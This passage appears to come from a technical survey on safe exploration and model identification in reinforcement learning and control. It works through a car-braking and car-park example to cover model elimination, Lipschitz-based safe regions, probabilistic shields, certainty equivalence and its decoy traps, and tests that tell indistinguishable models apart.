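If no separating input exists, the designer can still look for the input that makes two models' predictions differ most. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) does this in a knockout tournament, where each comparison keeps only the better of two models. This suits experiments with few candidates and little time. It is risky for safe exploration because the losing model may fit only slightly worse. The agent would then drop a model that no observation had ruled out, along with the restrictions that model imposed.

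Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, choose the inputs while the system is running. At each step, their controller plans a short sequence of inputs that minimises

J − ωI

where J is the cost of poor control, I measures how informative the resulting data would be, and ω is a weight. The controller applies only the first input and then plans again. Fulton and Platzer's elimination rate forces tests at a fixed frequency, whatever they cost. With a weight, the controller tests when information is cheap and waits when it is expensive.

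Each planned output must be safe with high probability given the remaining uncertainty. The permitted risk falls with each update, so that the total over the run stays small. The plan must also end in a state from which another safe plan exists, so that the controller doesn't get trapped. The method allows less cautious inputs as the uncertainty shrinks. It needs no informative data at the start, but it assumes a stable linear system and a reasonable initial estimate of its parameters. A large weight ω alone doesn't guarantee that every parameter becomes known. Liu and Khosravi therefore also describe a version that adds small random disturbances to the inputs, and prove that the uncertainty then keeps falling.

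## Candidate sets too large to list

Even the finer grid of 26 candidates allows only 13 braking strengths. Real brakes can have any strength, and they may work less well at 30 metres per second than at 10, in which case no single number describes them. There are then infinitely many possible models, so the software can't run a monitor for each one.

When the candidate models share a formula and differ only in a few unknown numbers, a program can check them all together without listing them. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) does this for a simplified version of the cooling system in Google's data centres, in which each temperature is a weighted sum of the current readings and the control settings, plus random noise. The weights are unknown, but past data give a best estimate and a distance from it within which the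 true weights very probably lie. Before the controller tries a new setting, a program finds the highest temperature that any weights within that distance predict. If that temperature is below the limit, the controller may use the setting. Exploration starts from a setting engineers already know is safe, such as very high fan speed and water flow, and the range of permitted settings grows from there.

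Feng and colleagues' bounds can apply to unknown functions as well as unknown numbers. Both approaches still need a formula to start from.

### Sets of possible next states

Without a formula, the software can store, for each state and action, the set of next states that are still possible. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls this collection of sets an *uncertain model*. Choosing one next state from each set gives one deterministic model, and the uncertain model represents all the models that can be formed this way. With 100 states, five actions and three possible next states for each of the 500 combinations, the software stores only 1,500 next states to represent 3⁵⁰⁰ models, a 239-digit number.

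Elimination now removes entries instead of whole models. In a deterministic environment, one observed transition reduces the set for that state and action to the observed next state, which in this example rules out two thirds of the models. Realizability means that every set contains the true next state.

The drawback of this compact form is that it drops the link between speeds. In each of the original six candidates, the brakes had the same strength at every speed, so one test at 20 metres per second was enough to determine their strength at all speeds. With a separate set for each speed, a test at 20 doesn't narrow the set for 21 unless a further assumption connects them.

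### From one braking test to nearby speeds

The usual assumption limits how much an action's result can change between nearby states. If an agent takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the next states are at most L × d apart, where L is called a *Lipschitz constant*.

Suppose the car's brakes may vary in strength with speed. The engineers know only that one second of braking takes off between 2 and 8 metres per second, and that L is at most 1.2. Before any test, a car that starts braking at 21 could end the second anywhere from 13 to 19. The engineers then test the brakes for one second from 20, and the car ends at 16. If it had started at 21, its final speed would have been within 1.2 of 16, so between 14.8 and 17.2.

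| Starting speed | Possible speeds before any test | After a test from 20 to 16 | After a second test, from 18 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11 to 17 | 14.8 to 17 | 14.8 to 15.2 |
| 21 | 13 to 19 | 14.8 to 17.2 | 14.8 to 17.2 |
| 25 | 17 to 23 | 17 to 22 | 17 to 22 |
| 30 | 22 to 28 | 22 to 28 | 22 to 28 |

For a speed between two tested speeds, the tests determine the result almost exactly. Above the highest tested speed the ranges widen, and at 30 metres per second the tests don't narrow the range at all. The upper end of each range matters most for safety because it corresponds to the weakest possible braking. At 21 metres per second, braking is now guaranteed to reduce the car's speed by at least 3.8 metres per second, instead of 2.

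The result depends heavily on L. With L = 2, the test at 20 would no longer narrow the range at 25. Setting L too low is dangerous. If the brakes always take off exactly 4, the true constant is 1 and a car braking from 25 ends at 21. With L = 0.8, the software would wrongly conclude that the car must end at 20 or less.

Continuity doesn't help with the ice on the bridge, because a road can change from dry to icy within a metre. Any valid constant would be too large for tests on the approach road to reveal anything about the bridge.

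### Growing a safe region from its edge

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of extrapolation to enlarge a safe region step by step. The agent starts in a set of safe states that it already knows how to move around in. It adds another state to the set if, for some action there, every next state it hasn't ruled out is already in the set. Adding one state may allow others to be added, so the agent repeats the check until the set stops growing.

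In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, and beyond that the mud gets deeper until the robot can't move at −9 or 9. The Lipschitz constant for position is 3. Suppose the robot knows that the command −3 takes it from position 3 to position 0. From position 4, the same command must take it to within 3 × 1 = 3 of position 0, where the ground is firm. Position 4 is therefore safe, although the robot has never been there, and −4 is safe by the same reasoning.

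At position 4, the robot tries other commands and finds that −4.8 takes it to 0. The safe region now reaches from −4 to 4, so the robot can miss 0 by up to 4 in either direction and still be safe. The same command is therefore certain to return it to the safe region from up to 4/3 further out, at a position of about 5.3. The region keeps growing this way as the robot tests commands near the region's edge.

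To choose its tests, the algorithm estimates how many possible next states each test would eliminate across all states and actions, then divides that number by the steps needed to carry out the test. Bıyık and colleagues also tried choosing the test expected to enlarge the safe region most. That rule did well at first and then got stuck. In a second simulation, on hilly ground, the algorithm using this rule took about 1,780 of 2,000 actions near one edge of the region and left the other side largely unexplored.

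Both simulations have a one-dimensional state. The algorithm has to explore the states along the edge, and the number of these states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### The equilibrium between region and model

Yang and colleagues ask how far a safe region can grow. They define a safe region, or *feasible zone*, as a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

- None of its states is forbidden.
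- For every next state that could follow one of its pairs, the region also contains an action to take there.

An agent that starts in such a region can stay in it forever. Combining two safe regions gives another one, so each uncertain model has a largest safe region. To find it, a program calculates a danger score G for every state x and action u. The score is 1 if x is forbidden, and otherwise

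G(x, u) = γ × max over x′ of [ min over u′ of G(x′, u′) ]

where x′ runs through the possible next states, u′ through the actions available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The program starts with zeros everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly, so each round looks one step further ahead. With γ = 0.9, a pair scores 0.9³ = 0.729 if bad luck could bring the agent to a forbidden state in three steps even with the best actions. The pairs whose score remains 0 form the largest safe region.

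Each region in turn has a *least uncertain model*, the most precise one the agent can obtain without leaving the region. The agent tries every pair in the region, and the program removes two kinds of entries:

- Inside the region, it removes every next state except the one the agent observed.
- Everywhere, it removes each next state that doesn't fit into any complete model that agrees with the remaining sets and respects the Lipschitz constant.

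Yang and colleagues' method, *safe equilibrium exploration*, alternates between the two calculations. It finds the largest safe region, explores it, updates the model, and then looks for a larger region.

Updating the model only removes possible next states, so the old region is still safe under the new model, and the new largest region must contain it. The region therefore never shrinks, and the model never becomes less certain. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many possible next states to remove, so the process must stop. The region is then the largest one for the model, and the model is the least uncertain one for the region. Yang and colleagues call this pair the equilibrium of safe exploration. They also prove that updating the model in stages leaves no more uncertainty than a single update based on the final region.

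The equilibrium region can be smaller than the one an agent with the true model could use, because the model may still be uncertain outside it. For continuous states, the theorem shows that a pair that has stopped changing is an equilibrium, but it does not show that the process reaches one in a finite number of rounds.

Yang and colleagues assume that experimenters can start each run in any state, whereas Bıyık and colleagues' robot has to travel to each test along moves it already knows. Their robot must also always be able to return to its starting set to count as safe. Yang and colleagues require only that the agent can avoid forbidden states forever, so their safe region can include places from which it can't return.

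### Why growth needs a link to the outside

Yang and colleagues prove that a region can't grow if observations inside it affect only the sets of possible next states for pairs inside it. If it did grow, the added pairs would lie outside the old region, so their possible next states would be the same as before, and those states would all fall within the enlarged region. The enlarged region would then already have been safe under the old model, which contradicts the assumption that the old region was the largest safe one.

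At least one pair outside the region must therefore lose a possible next state, even though the agent has no data from there. Yang and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs some form of continuity, but the proof requires only some connection between pairs inside the region and pairs outside it. In the original car example, the braking strength was the same at every speed, so one test was enough to widen the car's choice of actions without any Lipschitz constant.

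### Why the exact update is hard to compute

To decide whether a next state is still possible, the program must check whether at least one complete model includes it. Yang and colleagues represent the problem as a network. Each point is a possible transition, and a line joins two points if they concern different state-action pairs and together respect the Lipschitz constant. A complete model is a *clique*, a group of points that are all joined to one another, with one point for every state-action pair.

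Finding a clique of a given size is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Yang and colleagues infer that the exact update is NP-hard too, but they show only that it is a special case of the clique problem, and special cases can be easier. This one is easy when the state is a single number, like the car's speed. To test a value, the program can provisionally accept it, then repeatedly delete any value in the other sets that has no compatible partner in at least one set besides its own. If no set becomes empty, the smallest remaining values in each set form a valid model.

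For the general case, Yang and colleagues use a simpler test. It removes a possible next state if some other state-action pair has no possible next state compatible with it, and repeats until nothing changes. If L is large enough, the test never removes a true transition. It can leave impossible ones, because a next state may be compatible with some next state at every other pair even though those next states are incompatible with each other. The agent stays safe but may end up with a smaller region.

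Even the simpler test is slow. With N state-action pairs and at most M next states for each, its running time can grow in proportion to N³M³.

### Results of safe equilibrium exploration

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks. In the first, called a double integrator, the agent changes an object's speed and has to keep the object's speed and position within limits. In the second, it has to keep a pendulum close to vertical. In the third, it steers a constant-speed vehicle around a rectangular obstacle.

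| Task | Rounds until nothing changed | Share of the true largest region found | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 8 | 100% | 0 |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% | 0 |
| Vehicle and obstacle | 10 | 96% | 0 |

The initial sets were centred on the true next states, so the absence of violations was expected. For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the missing half was impossible to explore safely or the simplified update missed it.

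The results are very sensitive to L. The true constant for the double integrator is 1.73. With L set to 1.90, the method still found the whole region but needed 10 rounds instead of 8. With L set to 2.00, it stopped after two rounds, having found about 1 percent of the region. The results depend as much on the agent's starting knowledge. In the double integrator and pendulum tasks, the agent began with an exact model of a small area around the resting position. When Yang and colleagues reduced that area to a single point in the double integrator, the method found 0.04 percent of the region.

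An engineer therefore needs a value of L that is only slightly too high. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the region is useful, or estimating L statistically from the steepest changes in recorded data. The safety proof requires L to be above the true constant, and neither method guarantees this.

### Noise and a rule for stopping

Both previous methods assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* allows random disturbances of limited size. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a best estimate and a margin of error for every state and action, with smaller margins near existing data. A function is a plausible model if it has stayed within the margins at every update, so the set of plausible models can only shrink. If the designers know a bound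 on how irregular the true dynamics are, the true model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

The agent learns in one continuous run, without resets. Each plan must be safe under every plausible model and must lead, under at least one of them, to a state and action where the uncertainty is at least ε_d. Exploration stops when no such plan exists.

Every such plan provides useful data, even if the agent misses its target. If it ends up close to the planned path, it collects data near the uncertain place. If it strays far from the path, the uncertainty somewhere along the way must have exceeded a smaller tolerance ε_c. The two tolerances are related by

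ε_d = ε_c + L_w (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)(ε_c + η)

where H is the number of steps in the plan, η is the largest disturbance, and L and L_w limit how quickly the dynamics and the uncertainty change between nearby states. With H = 10, ε_c = 0.1, L_w = 0.1 and no disturbances, ε_d is 0.2 if L = 1 but about 1.23 if L = 1.5. When small differences grow at each step, long plans therefore allow exploration to stop while the model is still imprecise, unless ε_c is much smaller. The number of rounds needed grows somewhat faster than 1/ε_c².

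A second algorithm, SageDynX, can stop earlier. It compares the best reward possible under any plausible model with a reward the agent can guarantee under all of them, and stops when the difference is small. A car using this rule would stop testing its brakes once even the most favourable result could save it only a few seconds.

In simulations of a racing car and a drone, SageDynX had a higher total loss than a controller that knew the dynamics, but the gap was about a tenth as large as it was for a method that explored first and optimised afterwards. For the racing car, SageDynX calculated each sequence of controls in about 32 milliseconds.

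### Probabilities kept as intervals

A set of possible next states treats a one-in-a-million crash the same as a likely one. If designers accept a small risk, the software also needs probabilities. It can keep an interval for each unknown probability, and every value in the interval is a candidate. Suppose the car's tyres slip in 10 of 100 braking tests. A standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then puts the probability of a slip between 4.9 and 17.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 100 slips in 1,000 tests, the interval narrows to between 8.2 and 12.0 percent.

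Such intervals can't rule out a transition. After 100 tests without a slip, the probability of a slip could still be as high as 3.6 percent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes either that designers know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5 percent, 100 tests without a slip are enough to conclude, with the stated confidence, that slips don't happen.

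Their shield works with a risk budget. Suppose the car may crash with a probability of at most 5 percent over the whole trip, and an action makes the tyres slip with a probability between 10 and 20 percent. After a slip, even the safest driving carries a 15 percent risk of a crash, and without a slip the risk is 2 percent. In the worst case, the total risk is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 percent, so the shield permits the action. If the probability of a slip could be as high as 30 percent, the total would be 5.9 percent and the shield would block the action. After each step, the car continues with the budget assigned to the state it has reached, so the shield accounts for small risks as they add up.

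Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits keeps the risk within the limit, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under further conditions, the shielded agent also loses almost no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for all values in the intervals.

To obtain the intervals, however, they sample every state-action pair in a simulator, including the dangerous actions, from 10 to 20,000 times each before the shield exists. The guarantee covers the learning that follows, but not this sampling. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its intervals from an existing dataset instead, which avoids new experiments but limits the shield to the data already recorded.

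In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, which included a media-streaming task and versions of Pacman, interval-based shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed when the number of samples was small or moderate. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per run, so the experiments couldn't detect small differences in risk.

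### Learning the intervals without a simulator

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to collect its data while it learns. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. By default, it updates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95 percent probability. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those nearly as safe as the safest one.

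At the start the intervals are wide, so almost every action looks dangerous. The shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. It may block a harmless action permanently, because the agent never collects the data that would show it is safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5 percent of its steps and choose at random among all actions. When they restricted the random choices to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. The method can't guarantee safety during learning because the random choices are unrestricted.

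The shield still made the final policies much safer. In a task with a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, an agent without a shield had an unsafe outcome in 40 percent of episodes, and the shielded agent had none. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shielded agent also took the risky road, which is 100 steps long. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99 to 4 percent but also reduced the reward from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield calculated from the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.9 at a similar level of risk.

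The shield doesn't always reach its target. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, the final policy was unsafe in about 8 percent of episodes. The agent often had no action that met the 95 percent requirement, and the default method for estimating intervals has no statistical guarantee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shields that guarantee a limit on the total risk, but they require the true probabilities.

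The table compares what each method requires with the protection it gives while the agent collects data.

| Method | What designers must supply | Safety during data collection |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | Lipschitz constants and a safe starting set with known moves | Guaranteed |
| Yang and colleagues | A Lipschitz constant and sets containing every true next state | Guaranteed |
| Lu and colleagues | A linear form for the model and one safe action | High probability in each run |
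| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | A safe starting set and bounds on the noise and on the irregularity of the dynamics | Probability of at least 1 − δ for the whole run |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | A simulator that can sample every state and action | None during sampling; limited risk once the shield is in place |
| Brorholt and colleagues | A list of the possible transitions | No guarantee |

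## Models that no safe observation can separate

Every test so far compares models by their predictions, so none can distinguish two models that predict the same results for every action the agent is allowed to take. The car's last two candidates, which differ only in whether the bridge is icy, are such a pair.

### The same predictions under the permitted policies

Take two models m and m′, the history h of everything observed so far, and a set Π of policies that the agent may follow from now on. The models are *indistinguishable* after h under Π if

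Pₘ(o | h, π) = Pₘ′(o | h, π)

for every policy π in Π and every finite sequence o of future observations. If the agent sees the full state, it is enough to compare single transitions. The models must then give the same probabilities to the next state for every state and action that some policy in Π can reach.

Each policy in Π adds conditions that the two models have to meet. Removing policies removes conditions, so groups of indistinguishable models can only stay the same or grow. The six original candidates show this:

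| Permitted policies | Groups of indistinguishable candidates |
|---|---|
| All policies, including driving onto the bridge | Six groups of one |
| Policies that are safe under all six candidates | Three pairs, each sharing a braking strength |
| Staying parked | One group of six |

The agent's history matters because an earlier action can remove its only chance to run a test. In Fulton and Platzer's example, setting x to 0 makes two models permanently indistinguishable.

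The opposite change can't happen if Π contains every policy that is safe under all the surviving models and the agent removes only models that an observation contradicts. A policy may depend on observations, so Π already includes plans that run a new test only after an observation has shown it to be safe. For example, if ruling out weak brakes would let the car drive faster, Π already includes the plan "brake for one second, and drive faster later if the speedometer shows 16". Two models that agree under every policy in Π will therefore also agree under any policy that becomes safe later.

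### Where the difference lies

Some models make the same predictions under every policy, safe or not. MIT OpenCourseWare has a puzzle about a machine with two buttons and a light. During an hour of presses in various orders, the 0 button always turns the light off and the 1 button always turns it on. One model of the machine has two internal states, off and on. Another also counts presses of 1, but the count never affects the light. No sequence of presses can distinguish these models. Models can differ in this way only if some of the state is hidden. If the agent sees the full state, two models that make the same predictions under every policy can differ only in situations the agent can never reach.

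The two bridge models do differ in a situation the car can reach, but the safety rule forbids the only distinguishing action.

In other cases the difference is safe to observe, but the agent's own policy never leads to it. Suppose the car needs a parking space every day but has time to try only one of two car parks, one by the station and one by the market. Two models both predict a free space at the station on 50 percent of days. For the market, one predicts a space on 20 percent of days and the other on 60 percent. If the car always goes to the station, it never finds out which model is right, although a trip to the market would be harmless.

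### Models that only need more data

Models can also survive together for a long time simply because their predictions are close. Gopalan and Mannor (2015), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, use a measure that separates this case from the others. For a false model m and a policy π, it is

D(m, π) = Σ w(s) × Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) ln [ p(s′ | s, π(s)) / pₘ(s′ | s, π(s)) ]

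The outer sum runs over states s and the inner one over next states s′. The true model is p, and w(s) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state s. D is the average evidence against m per step, in nats. Data collected under π can separate m from p if and only if D is positive.

In the tyre example, each braking test gave 0.116 nats of evidence on average, and eliminating the worn-tyre model took about 49 tests. If worn tyres slipped in 11 percent of tests instead of 30 percent, while new tyres still slipped in 10 percent, each test would give only 0.0005 nats on average, and elimination would take about 11,000 tests. For the two bridge models, D is exactly zero under every safe policy, so no number of safe observations can separate them.

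Gopalan and Mannor study *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its current probability, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. The weight of a false model shrinks roughly in proportion to

exp(−Σ n(π) D(m, π))

where n(π) is the number of steps taken under policy π. If the market car park really has a space on 60 percent of days, each visit there gives 0.38 nats against the model that predicts 20 percent. Ten visits typically cut that model's weight to about a fiftieth. A thousand visits to the station leave it unchanged.

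### Trusting the most likely model

A common way to build a controller that learns is to find the most likely model, act as if it were true, and update it after each observation. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analysed it for a finite list of models with random transitions, each paired in advance with its own policy. They proved that the most likely model eventually settles on some model m* with

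pₘ*(s′ | s, π*(s)) = p(s′ | s, π*(s)) for all s and s′

where π* is the policy paired with m*. The model therefore matches the truth for the actions that it recommends itself. It may be wrong about all the others. This result is known as *closed-loop identification*, because the learner identifies only how the environment behaves while this particular controller is running it.

The car parks show how this can go wrong.

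| | Space at the station | Space at the market | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic model | 0.5 | 0.2 | Station |
| True model | 0.5 | 0.6 | Market |

Suppose the two models start out equally likely and the software picks the pessimistic one because it comes first on the list. The car goes to the station. Both models assign a probability of 0.5 to finding a space there, so they remain tied whatever the car finds. The car never tries the market, and it finds a space on 50 percent of days instead of the 60 percent it could have had.

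Trying each car park once at the start doesn't solve the problem. The chance that the market car park is full on the first visit is 40 percent under the true model and 80 percent under the pessimistic one, so finding it full makes the pessimistic model twice as likely as the true one. The car then returns to the station for good, and the ratio stays at two. Even if the first visit succeeds, two failures immediately afterwards put the pessimistic model ahead. Overall, the car has about a 55 percent chance of getting stuck at the station.

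Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition for this trap. They call a false model a *decoy* if its best policy is worse than the true best policy but the model correctly predicts that policy's results. If a finite list of models contains a decoy, then for some initial data the learner has a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of following the decoy's policy forever. If the list contains no decoy, the learner's total loss grows only logarithmically with time. The theorem covers many kinds of feedback, including reinforcement learning in repeated episodes, but it assumes that all models on the list agree on which results are possible.

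The pessimistic car-park model is a decoy. It would stop being one if it predicted a space at the station on 40 percent of days, because every trip to the station would then provide evidence against it. Slivkins and colleagues show that in several standard problems, such as choosing among options whose average reward is a linear function of their features, almost every instance has a decoy.

Controllers with continuous settings have the same problem. Suppose a cruise control measures the deviation x of the car's speed from its target and applies a correction u. The next deviation is ax + bu plus random noise, with a and b unknown. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee point out in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) that a controller with a fixed rule u = Kx can learn only the sum a + bK. With K = −1, a model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 and a model with a = 0.9 and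 b = 0.4 both predict that the deviation halves at each step. If the controller switched to K = −0.5 for a while, the models would predict factors of 0.75 and 0.7, and it could tell them apart.

### When every action is informative

In 1974, Mandl gave a condition under which certainty equivalence finds the true model. For any two different models m and m′ on the list,

pₘ(· | s, a) ≠ pₘ′(· | s, a) for every state s and every action a

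The dot stands for all possible next states, so the two models must give different probability distributions over the next state whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't avoid getting evidence about which model is right.

A queue with an unknown arrival rate comes close to this ideal. In Gopalan and Mannor's version, the agent chooses between fast and slow service, and it learns about the rate from new arrivals either way. Most problems are further from the ideal. Even a choice between two options with unknown rewards fails Mandl's condition, because trying one option gives no information about the other (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*). The car example also fails the condition, because all six candidates predict the same result when the car holds its speed.

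Doshi and Shreve later weakened the condition. In *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains*, they choose at random among the models whose likelihood is nearly the highest, and prove that this identifies the true model. In the car-park example, their method would send the car to the market on some days if "nearly" allows a likelihood ratio of two. According to *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2021), it is unclear whether either condition is enough when there are infinitely many states. Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, studied certainty equivalence with infinitely many states and a continuous range of models instead of a finite list.

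### Forced exploration and optimism

Without Mandl's condition, the agent needs a reason to try actions that look bad under its favourite model. One solution is to force it to try every action repeatedly, at a rate that falls over time but never reaches zero. The car would then visit the market often enough to learn the truth. These trials add to the agent's loss. Vignola and colleagues report that for linear systems like the cruise control, exploration strategies achieve a total loss of order √T over T steps, and that no method can do better in the worst case.

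Optimism avoids some of the wasted trials. Mete and colleagues trace the idea to Kumar and Becker (1982), who noticed that a learner using certainty equivalence can get stuck on a model that is too pessimistic about the best available reward, but never on one that is too optimistic. When the learner settles on a model, that model correctly predicts the results of the policy that is optimal for it, so the agent receives the predicted reward. The best reward available in the true environment must be at least that high.

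Kumar and Becker corrected this bias by adding a bonus to each model's log-likelihood:

score(m) = ln(likelihood of m) + w(t) × (best average reward under m)

The weight w(t) has to grow without limit, so that it eventually outweighs any fixed lead, but more slowly than t, so that it can't outweigh steadily growing evidence against a model. Suppose the pessimistic car-park model is twice as likely as the true one, a lead of ln 2 or about 0.693, and w(t) = √t. The best average reward is 0.5 under the pessimistic model and 0.6 under the true one, so the true model takes the lead when 0.1√t exceeds 0.693, which happens on day 49. The car then goes to the market and starts to collect evidence that can distinguish the two models.

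Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, argue that current neural-network agents have the same weakness. DreamerV3, for example, fits a model to recorded data, then trains its policy inside that model, much as certainty equivalence does. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the model's predictions towards outcomes with higher rewards. On a set of Atari games, this raised the average score from 97 to 153 percent of human performance.

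Safety can rule out each of these remedies. Forced exploration would eventually send the car onto the bridge, and optimism would do so at once. Doshi and Shreve's random choice would also be unsafe. The two bridge models are exactly tied, so if the software gave them equal chances, it would act on the model in which the bridge is firm about half the time.

A car that takes only actions that are safe under every surviving model can still use these methods to find out which model of the market car park is correct, as long as it can reach both car parks without crossing the bridge. If the market is on the far side, the car has to keep using the station, and it cannot eliminate either model of the market.

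### Predictions that merge with the truth

When outcomes are random, a false model may never fall below the elimination threshold. Sunehag and Hutter describe what becomes of such a model, using a result about the *merging of opinions*. Let μ be the true model, ν a false one, and hₜ the history after t steps under the agent's policy. With probability 1, one of two things happens:

- The ratio ν(hₜ)/μ(hₜ) falls towards 0, so any fixed threshold eventually eliminates ν.
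- The predictions of ν and μ about the rest of the run become the same. More precisely, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any future event shrinks to 0.

The proof follows the ratio over time. If μ is true, the ratio's expected value after the next step is never higher than its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property must converge to a limit. Each observation multiplies the ratio by ν's probability for that observation divided by μ's. If the limit is above 0, these factors must approach 1, so the two models agree more and more closely about the next observation. The full theorem extends this agreement to the entire future.

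Suppose a false tyre model predicts extra slips while the tyres are being run in. It puts the probability of a slip at 20 percent in the first test, 15 percent in the second, and 10 × (1 + 1/n) percent in the nth. The true probability is always 10 percent. Over infinitely many tests, the expected total evidence against the false model is less than 0.1 nats, far below the 5.70 needed to eliminate it, so it will probably stay on the list forever. By the thousandth test it puts the probability of a slip at 10.01 percent, so its remaining error hardly matters for this test.

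Merging applies only to the path the agent follows. As long as the car keeps going to the station, the pessimistic model predicts future trips perfectly, even though it is wrong about the market by 40 percentage points. The theorem also gives no rate, so the agent can't use it to determine how close its surviving models are to the truth after a given number of steps.

### Checking whether a safe test remains

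An agent shouldn't have to drive around for years to discover that its last two models are indistinguishable. If the models are deterministic, the agent sees the full state, and there are finitely many states, a program can settle the question by searching the models themselves:

1. Start from the current state and the surviving set.
2. For each permitted action, compare the next states that the surviving models predict.
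3. If two predictions differ, stop. The path to this state, followed by this action, is a safe test.
4. If all the predictions agree, add the predicted state to the list of states to examine, unless it is already there.
5. Repeat from line 2 for every state on the list. If the list runs out, no safe test remains.

The search is simple because the surviving models can be treated as a single model until their predictions differ. With n states, the shortest safe test takes at most n actions, since it never needs to visit the same state twice.

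For the car with brakes of strength 4, the search covers the approach road, the turn-off and the side road, with speeds and positions rounded to a grid. Both models predict the same result for every permitted action, so elimination is finished and the software can set Fulton and Platzer's elimination rate to zero.

If part of the state is hidden, the program has to track the hidden part under each model. Moore studied this problem in 1956 for *automata*, machines with a finite number of internal states. To compare two models, the program searches over pairs (q, q′), where q is the internal state in one model and q′ is the internal state in the other. Each action updates both states. The search succeeds when it reaches a pair whose visible outputs differ.

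If every action is always available, the shortest test for models with n and n′ internal states takes at most

n + n′ − 2

actions. To see why, sort all n + n′ states into groups by their visible output. Then split each group whenever an action leads two of its members into different groups, and repeat. There are at least two groups at the start, or no test could ever succeed. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, and there can be no more than n + n′ groups, so the splitting ends after at most n + n′ − 2 rounds. Each round corresponds to one more action in the test.

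The two-button machine can reach this limit. Suppose a second model predicts that ten presses of the 1 button in a row will lock the light on permanently. This model needs 11 internal states: off, nine states to count the presses, and locked. The ordinary model has two, so the bound is 11 actions. The shortest test is to press 1 ten times and then 0 once to see whether the light goes off, which takes exactly 11 actions. An hour of varied presses could easily miss this sequence. Without a limit on the number of internal states, no finite experiment would be enough, because the machine might lock only after more presses than the experiment included.

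Safety constraints can rule out every test that would separate two models, or make the shortest one longer. If a locked light is forbidden, the tenth press is unsafe under the second model, so no safe test remains. Moore's bound assumes that the agent may take any action in any state. When some actions are forbidden, a safe test may need more actions, up to a general limit of nn′ − 1, one less than the number of state pairs. For two models with ten states each, that limit is 99 actions instead of 18. With more than two surviving models, the program has to track the internal state under each one, because every action must be safe under all of them.

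For models with random outcomes and a visible state, the program compares probabilities instead of single predictions. Finding an action whose outcome probabilities differ between two models is not always enough, because the agent may have to repeat it many times. Raskin and Sankur therefore look for regions where the agent can keep moving between all the states forever under both models. They call such a region *distinguishing* if it contains an action whose outcome probabilities differ between the models. Inside it, the agent can repeat that action until it identifies the right model with any desired confidence below certainty.

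The program finds these regions in polynomial time. It first discards the actions whose possible next states differ between the models, since such an action may identify the model in a single step and can be checked separately. For safe exploration, it would also have to discard the unsafe actions. A car that keeps returning to the approach road is in a distinguishing region for new and worn tyres. If it could brake only once, the result would still have different probabilities under the two models, but one test changes the lead of one model over the other by at most 1.10 nats, and elimination requires a lead of 5.70 nats.

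## What convergence to an indistinguishable set guarantees

Once no safe test remains, the car with brakes of strength 4 is left with two models and will never learn whether the bridge is firm. It can still choose its route well, because the two models differ only in their predictions about a road it is not allowed to use.

### Every permitted policy has a single value

Suppose the surviving models are indistinguishable under the permitted policies, and each reward depends only on the agent's actions and observations. The value of a permitted policy π under a surviving model m is then

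Vₘ(π) = Σ γᵏ × Σ Pₘ(o | h, π) r(o)

The outer sum runs over the steps k = 0, 1, 2, …. The inner sum runs over all sequences o of k + 1 observations, and r(o) is the reward at the end of the sequence. The formula depends on the model only through the probabilities Pₘ. Indistinguishable models give every sequence the same probability, so they give the policy the same value.

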